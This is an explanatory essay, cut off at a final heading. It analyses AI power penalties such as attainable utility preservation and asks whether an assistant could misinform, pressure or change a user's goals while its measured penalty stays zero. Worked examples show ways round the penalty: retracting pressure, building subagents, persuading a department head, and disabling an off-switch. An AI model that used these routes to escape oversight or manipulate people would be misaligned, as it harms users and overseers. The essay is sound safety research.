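# Can an AI reduce what people can achieve without gaining power? Manipulation, goal change and the limits of power penalties

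## What a power penalty measures, and whose abilities it leaves out

A power penalty reduces an artificial agent's reward when the agent changes, or in some versions increases, what it is able to do. Researchers in AI safety proposed such penalties because nobody knows how to write down everything people want from a capable machine. If the written goal leaves something out, the agent may damage it while doing its task, perhaps beyond repair. Designers therefore describe the task, penalize changes in the agent's power, and hope that people keep their own ability to get what they want. Alexander Matt Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the aim as agents that have limited impact on the world and do not autonomously seek power.

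Designers hope a power penalty will protect people, but the penalty depends on a measure of the agent's own power. An agent might mislead people, press them into choices or alter what they want with little change in that measure. Whether this can happen, and what designers should do if it can, is disputed.

### Reward, value and power

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from a score, called the reward, that it collects as it acts. At each moment the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a new state follows. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Later reward usually counts for less than immediate reward, and the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less.

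The value of an action, written Q, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan explains Q-values as a measure of "how well you can achieve your goals".

That definition allows Q to be computed for any goal, not just the agent's own. One can write the goal as a reward function and compute how well the agent could do at it from its current state. Turner calls the result attainable utility. A delivery robot with a full battery has high attainable utility for reaching the far end of the building, and also for watering the plants there, even though that isn't its job. Both values fall when the battery dies.

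Power is roughly the average of attainable utility over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view common in philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money helps with most goals, so it brings power; physical restraint hinders most, so it takes power away. Their measure for a state s is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

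V\*(s) is the attainable utility of goal R from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because power should reflect only the ability to shape future states, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each goal assigns every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets only that state's reward, which averages 1/2 across goals, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there can choose the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so its power is 2/3.

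A state's measured power depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be in the switched-off state, that state has the most power.

### The AUP penalty

The best-known power penalty is attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, motivate it with a factory robot whose designers have rewarded the wrong thing. The designers will notice and correct the mistake, but the correction is useless if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. The robot should therefore keep its ability to pursue the right goal, whatever that turns out to be. Since the designers cannot state the right goal, they supply a set of auxiliary goals, possibly random ones, and charge the robot for changes in its ability to pursue those:

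AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × (average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (average of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

Here s is the present state, a is the action being considered and R(s, a) is the task reward. Both averages are taken over the auxiliary goals, numbered i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if it takes the action, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the same quantity if it does nothing. The vertical bars make both gains and losses positive. The divisor expresses the change as a share of what the agent could have achieved anyway, so the result doesn't depend on arbitrary units. The designer chooses λ, the severity of the penalty.

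Suppose a robot earns 1 for crossing a room, λ is 0.67, and the two auxiliary goals are moving a crate and reaching a window. If the robot does nothing, each goal has a value of 10. If it takes the short route, it wedges the crate in a corner, and the values become 4 and 10. The average change is 3, or 0.3 after scaling, so the robot nets about 0.80 after the penalty. If it takes the long route, the values are 9 and 10, and it nets about 0.97. The robot therefore takes the long route, although nobody has told it that crates matter.

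AUP is stricter than a penalty on power itself, because it takes the absolute value of each change before averaging. An action that raised one auxiliary value by 3 and lowered the other by 3 would not change their average, but AUP would still penalize it. The penalty is zero only if the action leaves every auxiliary value unchanged.

Another version of the penalty counts increases in attainable utility in full and decreases as zero. In a later review of the 2018 post that proposed AUP, Turner (writing as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong) considers an agent that penalizes itself for becoming more able to maximize its own utility function, on the argument that an agent has little reason to hurt people except to gain power. In the crate example, this version gives the short route no penalty because no attainable utility increased, whereas AUP protects crates and vases by also counting losses.

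AUP penalizes gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, which matters when somebody is about to switch the agent off. Relative reachability, an older penalty, counts only losses in the agent's ability to reach various states of the world. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of both methods from DeepMind's safety researchers, compares this truncated penalty with AUP's absolute one. An agent penalized only for losses can disable its off switch without penalty, because staying on leaves it able to do more. AUP penalizes that gain as much as a loss of the same size.

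The formula uses doing nothing as its baseline, the course of events with which it compares an action. Turner and colleagues considered two other baselines. Comparing with the starting state penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted from the start may lead a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal to collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase is gone in that world. They chose instead to compare each action with doing nothing at that step.

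That choice has problems too. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent is not penalized for side effects that would also follow from doing nothing, and suggests "following the road" as a better default in such cases. On AXRP, Filan raised an example from a paper by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens a door, and unless it closes the door again, the wind will break a vase inside. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the do-nothing future, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Turner answered that the stepwise baseline was attractive partly because it lets people react to what the agent has done, but conceded that it does not distinguish a person's reaction from the wind. The same problem seems to apply to speech. After an agent has misled someone, the mistaken belief is part of the do-nothing future, so the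 agent receives no further penalty for leaving it uncorrected.

### What the first experiments tested

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tried AUP in five gridworlds, small levels in which the agent moves one square at a time or stands still. In each level they set out to catch one kind of bad behaviour:

- pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner
- bumping into a pacing human
- disabling an off-switch
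- saving a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- blocking a pallet on its way to a human

With 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, the full AUP agent reached the best outcome in every level. An ordinary learner without a penalty wedged the crate, hit the human and disabled the off-switch. Two variants of AUP failed only in the off-switch level. One penalized only losses of ability. The other, which needed less computation, compared acting with a single step of waiting. After one idle step the agent could still disable the off-switch, so disabling it at once looked like almost no change. In the crate level, five random auxiliary goals were enough, which Turner and colleagues take as support for the idea that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. They did not test a version that penalizes only increases.

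None of the five levels contains a person whom the agent could persuade. The humans in two of them pace along a row or stand in a pallet's path. They have no beliefs or goals, and the agent cannot tell them anything. Nobody operates the off-switch, since the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. A commenter on TurnTrout's post complained that the button in an earlier version of this level could be a supervisor's signal or just an obstacle, and that there was no way to tell which from the level itself.

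A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live and die by simple rules. The researchers replaced the random goals with a single auxiliary goal, derived from a network that compresses the game screen into one number. On a task where new cells keep appearing at random, the AUP agent earned 111% of an unpenalized agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects, measured by how much it disturbed existing green patterns. On another task, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects.

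Turner and colleagues list "content recommenders which radicalize their users" among the harms that motivate the work, but they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". Their experiments are decent evidence that AUP can stop an agent from breaking things, but they provide no evidence either way about persuasion.

### Whose abilities count

Turner chose deliberately to measure the agent's abilities. His 2018 post defines impact as change in attainable utility and notes that one might expect this to mean the utility humanity can attain. Turner thought that was too complicated to measure, so he used the agent's own attainable utilities as a proxy. He added that this also produced more desirable behaviour.

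On AXRP, Filan asked why a penalty should count the robot's loss when it breaks a vase, since the harm is that the owner can no longer put the vase on the table. Turner agreed that convenience is a big part of the answer, since designers know which actions a robot can take and would struggle to list a person's. Turner also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit to how far people's prospects can fall. This assumes that the robot's abilities track what people value, which Turner said "isn't always true". It also assumes that people remain able to correct the robot, but "able" is ambiguous, because someone whom the robot has talked out of using the off-switch can still reach it.

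*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the future options AUP protects are the agent's own. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead bases its measure on people's capability to attain a wide variety of goals.

Three quantities are easy to confuse in this debate. One is measured power, the number that a given penalty computes for the agent using specific auxiliary goals and a specific baseline. This number may leave out some of the agent's real influence.

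Human ability is how well a person could achieve each of a range of goals, given how that person would really act. Attainable utility in Turner's sense, by contrast, assumes the best possible policy. A driver with a false map has the same roads and the same shortest route as before, but still gets lost. If the AUP formula were applied to the driver instead of the robot, with no other change, it would not register the effect of the false map.

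The remaining quantity is how well things turn out by the goals the person held to begin with. Either this or human ability can fall without the other. A butler who supplies what his employer wants but secretly hides the car keys serves the employer's goals while reducing what the employer could do if those goals changed. Someone who loses interest in an old ambition may be as capable as ever, but the ambition goes unmet.

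### Misinformation, pressure and goal change

An agent can affect people through what they believe, choose or want without changing physical things such as roads or car keys. Misinformation makes people worse at choosing how to reach their goals, without changing the goals. For example, a traveller who wants the last train home misses it because she was told it leaves at 10:40, when it leaves at 10:20. The same false belief harms every other goal that depends on it, so someone who believed it and was meeting a friend off that train would also arrive too late.

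Pressure leads a person to the same choice whatever their goals are. If a salesman keeps customers at the counter until they sign for an extended warranty, everyone signs, whether or not they have a use for it. A single sale doesn't prove pressure, because a customer who wanted the warranty would have bought it anyway. The evidence is that the customer would have signed even if they had wanted something else. This kind of pressure doesn't require lying, and customers who wanted the warranty are no worse off by their own goals, although their preference no longer determines the outcome. An AI assistant that is rewarded whenever its user picks a particular one of two projects would have a motive to apply the same kind of pressure.

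Goal change alters what a person wants without reducing their ability to pursue it. For example, a student who planned to become a nurse might spend a year watching videos about trading shares, come to want a career in trading instead, and pursue it competently. The videos may all have been accurate, and she may have as many options as before. She would be doing badly by the goals she held at the start of the year, but may be doing better than ever by her new ones.

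## The case that limiting power is enough

Turner responds to worries about persuasion by arguing that an agent built to make paperclips has no use for people's beliefs in themselves. If it deceives people, it probably does so because deception makes it better able to make paperclips, that is, more powerful. A penalty on gaining power would then remove the motive, and the designers wouldn't have to define deception or find out what the people around the agent value.

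### Why catastrophe should come from power-seeking

*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) calls an event a catastrophe for someone if it destroys their ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is an objective catastrophe because it does this to a great many agents, whatever their goals. Other events are catastrophes only for agents with peculiar values, such as one for which everything is ruined as soon as anyone ties a shoe.

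Turner argues that human beings are sturdier than that. Their values may be complicated, but people who still have energy, resources, time and competence can usually make something they value, even after a loss elsewhere. He considers an event that traumatizes people so badly that they can no longer get what they want, but leaves every other creature unchanged. He doesn't accept this as a case of fragile values, because the same people have also become worse at surviving and at building red cubes, so they have lost power in general. By that reasoning, mass misinformation would also count as a loss of human power, but goal change wouldn't obviously do so.

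If people's prospects depend mostly on keeping control, the danger is that another agent takes it. Turner imagines an ogre and a giant, each rewarded for being powerful. They have the same reward function but still fight, because most things either might want to do require resources the other holds. Agents with more ordinary goals compete in the same way. Turner therefore conjectures: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Here, a goal is unaligned if an agent could pursue it as well as possible, with enough weight on the future, and still not do what people want.

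Turner rests the conjecture on two claims: humanity's long-run prospects stay reasonably good as long as people control the future, and an agent realistically has reason to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. He was fairly sure of the second claim, except for "evil" goals that directly reward harming people. He also allowed for accidents, such as an AI that mismanages a power grid and triggers a nuclear war, and left out the combined effects of many people deploying similar systems. The first claim looks shakier when an AI can persuade people, because those who vote, spend and sign as it suggests formally keep control while the AI guides their choices.

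Turner separately proved that optimal policies for most goals tend to seek power in simplified environments that the agent can observe completely. These theorems don't show that catastrophes result from power-seeking, as the conjecture requires, and he argues for that link only informally.

### From the conjecture to a penalty

The practical proposal depends on the contrapositive. If every catastrophic optimal policy seeks power, an optimal policy that doesn't seek power isn't catastrophic. Joe Collman, commenting on Turner's post, objected that the published sentence doesn't justify this inference. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but it doesn't follow that they would live if they had oxygen. Collman suggested a stricter sentence that Turner had used in discussion: for goals that aren't evil, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason.

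The stricter wording supports the inference much better, but it is also a much stronger claim. A tendency for catastrophes to come from power-seeking isn't enough to support the inference. Suppose that 90 out of 100 goals have catastrophic optimal policies, 81 through power-seeking and 9 in some other way, and that the other 10 have harmless optimal policies that don't seek power. Power-seeking then accounts for nine-tenths of the catastrophes, but nearly half of the optimal policies that don't seek power (9 of 19) are still catastrophic.

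Turner assumes the strict version and uses it to build what he calls the conceptual version of AUP. The agent receives its task reward minus a scaled penalty for changing its power, where "power" has its everyday meaning rather than a mathematical definition. A paperclip agent of this kind might read a manual and make production slightly more efficient, but it wouldn't build lots of factories or copy itself.

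A penalty on gaining power could protect values that nobody has told the agent about. Suppose its owners care about a wetland next to the factory. The agent would need land, machinery and freedom from interference to destroy wetlands on a large scale, and acquiring any of these would make it more powerful. If it starts to drain the wetland next door, the owners can switch it off, because it hasn't gained the power to stop them. The agent only has to keep track of its own abilities, so it needs no model of wetlands or of its owners' feelings.

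Under the penalty, an agent can still gain power if the plan's reward is large enough. Turner would start with a very severe penalty and relax it until the agent does something useful. Suppose a useful plan earns 1 and adds 1 unit of power, while a takeover earns 5 and adds 10 units. At a severity of 0.9, the useful plan nets 0.1 and the takeover nets −4, so the designers get the useful plan first and can stop there. This works if catastrophic plans add far more power than useful ones, such as ten times as much. The penalty must also measure the power that a plan adds. If a manipulative plan earned 1 and added only 0.1 to measured power, it would become worthwhile long before the useful plan did as the penalty was relaxed.

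Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that a conceptual solution like this achieves much. He argued that telling an agent to be nice or to preserve human autonomy would also solve the problem conceptually. Turner thought power was more likely to have a precise definition, because many intuitions about it already have mathematical counterparts. He later said he was claiming only that the concept is right, and that this should make people just slightly more confident that any implementation would restrain a superintelligent agent.

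### What an agent would gain by persuading people

Commenters raised the problem of persuasion soon after Turner presented the conceptual version of AUP. One recalled an earlier complaint that AUP does nothing to stop an agent from learning how to convince people to do things. Another asked what would stop the agent from getting someone else to fill the world with paperclips while its own power stayed the same.

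Turner responded to the complaint about persuasion by asking why the agent would try to convince anyone of anything, or get someone else to do something catastrophic, unless this raised its own attainable utility. In the case of the recruited paperclip-maker, he said that AUP penalizes the plan because it increases the agent's ability to have paperclips maximized.

The reply seems right about the concept of power. A general who never fires a gun is still powerful, and an agent that has talked a government into building paperclip factories has gained power in any ordinary sense, even if it owns nothing. So the reply covers any misinformation or pressure that an agent would use to get into a better position, which is a good deal of it. But Turner said explicitly that he was discussing the concept and not any particular formula, and an actual agent responds to the formula.

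The reply also treats persuasion as a source of new power. The commenter who had recalled the complaint suggested instead that an agent might learn how to persuade people and then be dangerous because it kept operating. Turner thought that the bad consequences come with a change in who has power. In his view, if an agent is already powerful and nothing terrible has happened, its continued existence isn't much of a problem compared with the status quo. This is plausible for an army that stays in barracks, but less reassuring for an agent that can already persuade people and has so far had no occasion to do so.

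### The health assistant

Another commenter described an assistant trained to keep its user healthy, whose objective is best satisfied if the user is dead, because dead people don't fall ill. Killing the user wouldn't give the assistant more power, and would probably lead other people to switch it off. The motive comes directly from the task, and the commenter pointed out that the same could happen with any objective that an agent can meet by destroying things.

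Turner agreed that an agent might do this, but he argued that such a death isn't a catastrophe in his sense. He likened that sense to the one in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which is about threats to the future of humanity as a whole. The agent might still do bad things, but it would pose no existential threat.

That reply saves the conjecture but makes it much narrower than it first seemed, a claim only about humanity keeping control of its future. The dead user has lost the ability to achieve practically every goal, which is how Turner defines a catastrophe for an individual, yet the claim doesn't cover that death. Nor does it cover an assistant that lies to one user or presses a family into a ruinous investment, whether or not the assistant gains power by doing so. A penalty on losses of power as well as gains might deter the killing, because the assistant would expect to lose its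 abilities when people switched it off. But Turner told the same commenter that penalizing increases alone should work fine, and that version would not penalize the killing.

### Using the task itself as the auxiliary goal

Turner knew that an agent could get around a penalty based on an ordinary auxiliary goal. Suppose the goal is survival, with a reward of 1 whenever the agent is switched on. A very capable agent could build a device that monitors its behaviour and, whenever it starts optimizing for survival, limits its chance of surviving to the original level. The agent could then become hugely powerful without increasing its measured ability to survive. Also in 2020, Turner proposed dropping the separate auxiliary goals and instead measuring the agent's ability at its own task, R. He kept the rest of the AUP penalty, with Q now standing for the attainable utility of R.

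According to the conjecture, an agent seeks power in order to do better at R, so the penalty should limit its ability to do R. The agent can't become better at R while that ability stays the same. It also can't score higher on the penalized reward than on R, because the penalty only subtracts.

Turner then made three repairs. He left out immediate reward, so that the agent pays nothing for simply doing its job. He counted only increases. And he changed the divisor to the amount the agent would lose by idling for one step, because the old divisor made the penalty shrink as the agent grew more capable. The result was:

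penalty = λ × max(F(a) − F(∅), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

F(a) is the attainable utility for R that the agent expects to have after action a, and F(∅) is the same quantity after one idle step. V(s) is the utility it can attain from the current state s if it acts optimally. If the divisor is zero, idling is already optimal, so the agent idles.

Suppose Ana has to choose between two projects, A and B, and her assistant earns a reward of 1 if B is done and 0 otherwise. If the assistant stays silent, Ana will choose the project she prefers, and the assistant thinks there is a one-half chance that this is B. If it persuades her, she will certainly choose B. Assume there is no discounting and the reward arrives one step after she decides. The assistant's expected future reward is then 1 if it persuades her and 0.5 if it stays silent. The increase is 0.5 and the divisor is also 0.5, so the penalty is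 λ. After the penalty, persuasion is worth 1 − λ, compared with 0.5 for silence, so the assistant leaves Ana alone whenever λ is above 0.5.

So far this supports Turner, since persuasion that serves the task is penalized. But if the assistant could make Ana certain to choose B by showing her accurate accounts, every number would be the same, so honest advice is penalized equally. And if Ana agrees and B is finished within a single step, the whole reward is immediate, F(a) and F(∅) are both zero, and there is no penalty for persuading her. Turner acknowledged the general weakness, which the researcher Evan Hubinger had pointed out to him, that this version is safe only if collecting reward one step at a time is safe.

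Victoria Krakovna expected such an agent to either do nothing or maximize its reward, depending on how severe the penalty was. Ana's assistant does this, switching from one to the other at 0.5. Shah similarly objected that he didn't know what it would mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Turner compared it to telling a factory manager to make plenty of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether it would count as an increase to lengthen working hours, or to use "effective propaganda" to get other people to hand over their paperclips. Turner called these good questions and left them for later.

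Krakovna also gave a counterexample to the conjecture itself, in which an AI that designs new viruses in a laboratory lets one escape, and the pandemic kills most life on Earth. The escape doesn't help the AI earn more reward, so the penalty would discourage it from reading biology textbooks but do nothing to prevent the pandemic. This example is harder to answer than the health assistant because it is clearly a catastrophe in Turner's sense. He can class it as an accident, which the conjecture allows for, but then the conjecture doesn't rule out accidents on that scale.

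The new formula was tested only in the off-switch gridworld. The agent disabled the switch only at severities of 0.125 or below, whereas a simple agent with separate auxiliary goals had done so at severities up to 1. Turner accepted that this was not thorough validation. Stuart Armstrong had also found a way around the formula. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can build a second machine to do the task while keeping its own measured ability low.

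At the end of the series, Turner gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and the conceptual version an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe if the conjecture was true, for a combined probability of about 60%. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. Even then he wasn't excited about restraining advanced AI this way, partly because competition would tempt developers to weaken the penalty, and partly because limiting each agent might not stop many agents from gradually pushing the world off course together. When he completed his doctorate in 2022, he called AUP pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence. He suspected that he had earlier been unwilling to admit how confused he was about the problem, and no specific new objection had changed his mind.

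## The case that a power penalty can miss the harm

Turner's defence relies on power in the everyday sense, but the penalty deducted from the reward is only a number that designers calculate from particular auxiliary goals and a particular baseline. An assistant might strongly influence someone's choices without changing that number.

### The two-project example

A made-up example, which nobody has run as an experiment, shows how this might happen. Ana again chooses whether project A or B goes ahead, and her assistant scores 1 if B is done. This time the assistant knows that she wants A. She picks the project she wants with probability 0.95, and otherwise picks the other by mistake. Before she picks, the assistant can send her one message or stay silent.

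The assistant has an AUP penalty with two auxiliary goals, booking meeting rooms and filing expense claims. Ana's choice doesn't affect how well the assistant could do either.

| Message | Chance of B | Assistant's penalty | Ana's mean ability over both goals | Chance that her original goal is met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Misinformation | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
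| Pressure | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Goal change | 0.86 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The misinformation swaps the labels on the two projects, and Ana believes it with probability 0.8. The chance of B is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so she gets A, which she wants, with probability 0.23. She would have failed just as often if she had wanted B, so her ability is 0.23 for either goal.

Under pressure, she picks B with probability 0.9 whatever she wants. Her ability is then 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B, with a mean of 0.50. The message that changes her goal makes her want B with probability 0.9, but she can still get what she wants 95% of the time. She therefore picks B with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.86, and her original goal, A, is met only 14% of the time.

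Because the penalty is always zero, the assistant's expected net reward equals the chance of B. It therefore presses Ana, and a more severe penalty wouldn't help, since any multiple of zero is zero. Turner's plan of starting with a very severe penalty and relaxing it fails at the first setting. Naiff and Goel (2023) question the plan more broadly in *Low-impact agency*, a review of this family of methods. The plan assumes that behaviour changes smoothly from safe but useless to effective but harmful, with a usable range in between. It also assumes that people can tell when they have left that range, although the agent may foresee long-term effects that they don't. Ana's case has no usable range, because the assistant presses her however severe the penalty is.

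A defender of AUP can fairly object that the example is rigged, because the penalty won't reflect what happens to Ana if the auxiliary goals have nothing to do with her. Turner and colleagues speculated that a small sample of "somewhat task-relevant" auxiliary goals would make an agent cautious in environments it can only partly observe. For instance, an agent that had first learned to handle vases and to clean would be penalized for anything that affected vases or made a mess. By this reasoning, the assistant should have auxiliary goals that depend on Ana's choice.

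### When the penalty would register the pressure

Let the auxiliary goals be "A is done" and "B is done", and suppose the assistant can't undo the effect of a message once Ana has heard it. The figures below leave out the severity and the divisor, which change the size of a penalty but can't make a zero penalty positive.

Suppose the assistant could also speak tomorrow, before Ana picks. If it does nothing today, it can still get A with probability 0.95 by staying silent, or B with probability 0.90 by pressing her tomorrow. If it presses her today, those probabilities become 0.10 and 0.90. Its ability to get A falls by 0.85, and its ability to get B doesn't change. AUP averages the absolute changes, which gives 0.425. A version that counts only increases gives 0, because the assistant could already have brought about B.

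If today is the assistant's last chance to speak, doing nothing leaves A at 0.95 and B at 0.05. Pressing Ana changes A to 0.10 and B to 0.90. The absolute version now gives 0.85 and the increase-only version 0.425, so both penalize the pressure.

Ana hears the same message in both cases and responds the same way. The penalty differs because it depends on what the assistant could otherwise have done tomorrow. A power penalty measures changes in ability, and an agent can use an existing ability without changing it. The assistant may have been able to sway Ana from its first day, or it may have gained that ability as she relied on it more.

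The variant of AUP that disabled its off-switch had the same weakness, since it could still have disabled the switch a step later. Turner and colleagues work through a case in which the only auxiliary goal is staying on. At the discount rate from their experiments, 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with being off.

The result is worse if the assistant can take its message back. Suppose it pressures Ana today but could undo this tomorrow by telling her to ignore what it said. An assistant pursuing A would do that, so its attainable utility for A is still 0.95. Its attainable utility for B is still 0.90, so today's penalty is zero. Tomorrow the assistant says nothing, which AUP never penalizes. Ana picks B with probability 0.90, and the total penalty is zero, even with the absolute version and the right auxiliary goals.

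*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proposes using an inaction rollout to account for delayed effects, such as a vase falling some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. The agent predicts what would happen if it acted now and then stayed idle for a while, and compares that with staying idle throughout. If the rollout continues until Ana has picked, the comparison captures the effect of the pressure.

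| Penalty for pressing Ana today | Absolute version | Increase-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary goals are the two office tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary goals are A and B, and the assistant could take the pressure back tomorrow | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary goals are A and B, and the assistant can't take it back but could have spoken tomorrow | 0.425 | 0 |
| Auxiliary goals are A and B, and today is the last chance to speak | 0.85 | 0.425 |
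| Auxiliary goals are A and B, and the agent compares its abilities after idling until Ana has picked | 0.85 | 0.425 |

Rollouts are therefore an improvement, but they have to be long enough. Turner and colleagues tested planning agents that looked ahead to the ninth step of a game that lasted at most twenty, and found that exactly how far they looked ahead didn't matter as long as it allowed for the relevant interaction. If an assistant plants a doubt in January about a decision that Ana will make in June, the rollout has to cover five months. The assistant also has to predict how she would act with and without the doubt, which is much harder than predicting the path of a vase.

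### Goals, sign and baseline

AUP and relative reachability, the older penalty on losing access to states of the world, are both cases of one general formula in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*:

penalty = sum over x of wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline state) − Vₓ(current state))

Each x is something the agent might achieve, Vₓ is how well the agent could achieve it, and wₓ is the weight the designer gives it. The function f turns a difference into a penalty. It can count only losses, only gains, or both. The designer has to choose the goals, weights, function and baseline state, and each choice can change the result in Ana's case.

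Adding more auxiliary goals makes it more likely that some of them depend on Ana, but it dilutes the penalty. Suppose the assistant has 100 auxiliary goals. One is "B is done", and the others are office tasks that it can certainly complete, each worth 1. If it presses Ana at the last chance, the value of "B is done" rises by 0.85 and the average changes by 0.0085. The pressure gains the assistant 0.85 in reward, so the severity would have to be about 100 to deter it. At that severity, any action that changed the average by 0.01 would incur a penalty of 1. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, any severity above 1 was already enough to stop the agent from finishing a level by reaching the goal, because finishing left it unable to pursue any auxiliary goal.

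Dilution isn't inevitable. A crate in a corner gets in the way of many goals, which is presumably why five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate level. If Ana's choice affected much of what the assistant might be asked to do, a broad set of goals would register it. But her choice might matter a great deal to her and hardly at all to the assistant's other possible tasks. The designers could give more weight to goals that depend on her, but they would first have to know which of her choices matter, and much of AUP's appeal was that it didn't require this knowledge.

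A penalty on average power would miss the pressure even at the assistant's last chance to speak, because the fall of 0.85 for A cancels the rise of 0.85 for B. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* makes a similar objection to penalizing lost empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions let it control the future. An agent that replaced a dish of sushi with a vase might have as much empowerment as before, even though the sushi was gone.

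The absolute version has the opposite problem of penalizing honest help. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to help her settle the choice today, and it does so honestly. She picks A with her usual reliability, so A stays at 0.95. If the assistant could otherwise have pressed her into B tomorrow, its ability to bring about B falls from 0.90 to 0.05, and the penalty is 0.425. The penalty is the same for pressing her into B, misinforming her or changing her goal, because any message that settles the choice leaves the chances of A and B adding up to 1. In this situation, the absolute version penalizes the assistant equally whether it helps Ana or thwarts her, and the increase-only version doesn't penalize it in either case.

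If the designers use the starting state as the baseline, the penalty gives the assistant a reason to stop Ana from choosing. At the start, it could bring about A with probability 0.95 or B with probability 0.90. Once she has freely chosen A, it can no longer sway her towards B, and it is penalized for losing that ability even though it did nothing. An experiment in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* produced this kind of interference. A dish of sushi moved along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent could reach its own goal just as fast without touching the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it.

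The result can also depend on the penalty's severity. When Turner and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline in their off-switch level, the agent disabled the switch at a severity of 0.67. They note that it would have left the switch alone only at a severity above 1. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* reports that in the same level the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline. Its experiments tried severities from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best, which probably explains the different results. Designers could search in the same way for a severity that protects people from persuasion, but only if they had a test that measured the harm. The gridworld researchers had a hidden performance score for each level, but designers have no such score for Ana.

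### Acting through other people

An agent can also keep its own abilities roughly the same and have something else act for it. Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could do this by building a second agent, called a subagent. AUP measures what the first agent could achieve, so the subagent's actions affect the penalty only if they change that.

According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's results, an agent can build a subagent to get around a penalty for gaining an ability, but not a penalty for losing one. This requires that the agent not control the subagent once the subagent starts to act. Otherwise, the agent could order it to pursue the auxiliary goals, which would raise the agent's own measured power. The agent must also avoid a large penalty while building the subagent, though Naiff and Goel consider the resulting restrictions loose.

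They regard subagents as a symptom of a more general problem, because an agent could instead convince a human to do its bidding. They compare this to the old question of whether an AI confined to a box could talk its keepers into letting it out. But they don't work out how their argument extends to people, and "do its bidding" is slightly inaccurate, because a person who would do anything the agent asked would be under its control and so add to its measured power. The agent could avoid the penalty more easily by convincing someone of one particular thing.

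Suppose the assistant again has the two office tasks as auxiliary goals, with £500 to spend on them. Ana's head of department controls £50,000. The assistant convinces the head that B deserves the money, and she spends all of it on B. She is no more willing than before to pay for the assistant's room bookings, so its measured power hasn't changed, even though £50,000 has gone to the project it wanted. If she had instead become willing to pay for whatever it suggested, it could have booked better rooms, and the penalty would have gone up. The penalty therefore discourages the assistant from making her obedient, but not from making her sincerely believe in B.

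Turner would count the head's support as a gain in power, but a formula based on room bookings and expense claims doesn't include it. Making the task itself the auxiliary goal would help, unless the assistant could already have convinced the head later. In that case, convincing her today might not count as an increase in power.

People are in some ways worse suited to this role than machines. An agent that builds a subagent can program it to help or hinder by exactly the amount that keeps a measured ability constant. Nobody can adjust a head of department so finely. Once convinced, she may talk to colleagues, change her mind or start asking the assistant for other things, any of which could affect its ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. But the agent doesn't have to build her, and she already has money and authority. The extension seems sound when she is convinced of something narrow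 and the auxiliary goals are unrelated to it. It is weaker when the auxiliary goals are many and varied, because the agent would have to keep its ability to achieve all of them roughly constant while acting through someone it doesn't control.

Penalizing changes to the world itself avoids this problem. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal to list billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize an agent for changing them from what they would otherwise have been. The £50,000 would count no matter who spent it. But someone would have to choose the list, and the assistant would also be penalized for changes that Ana and her head of department welcomed.

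### False beliefs as a by-product

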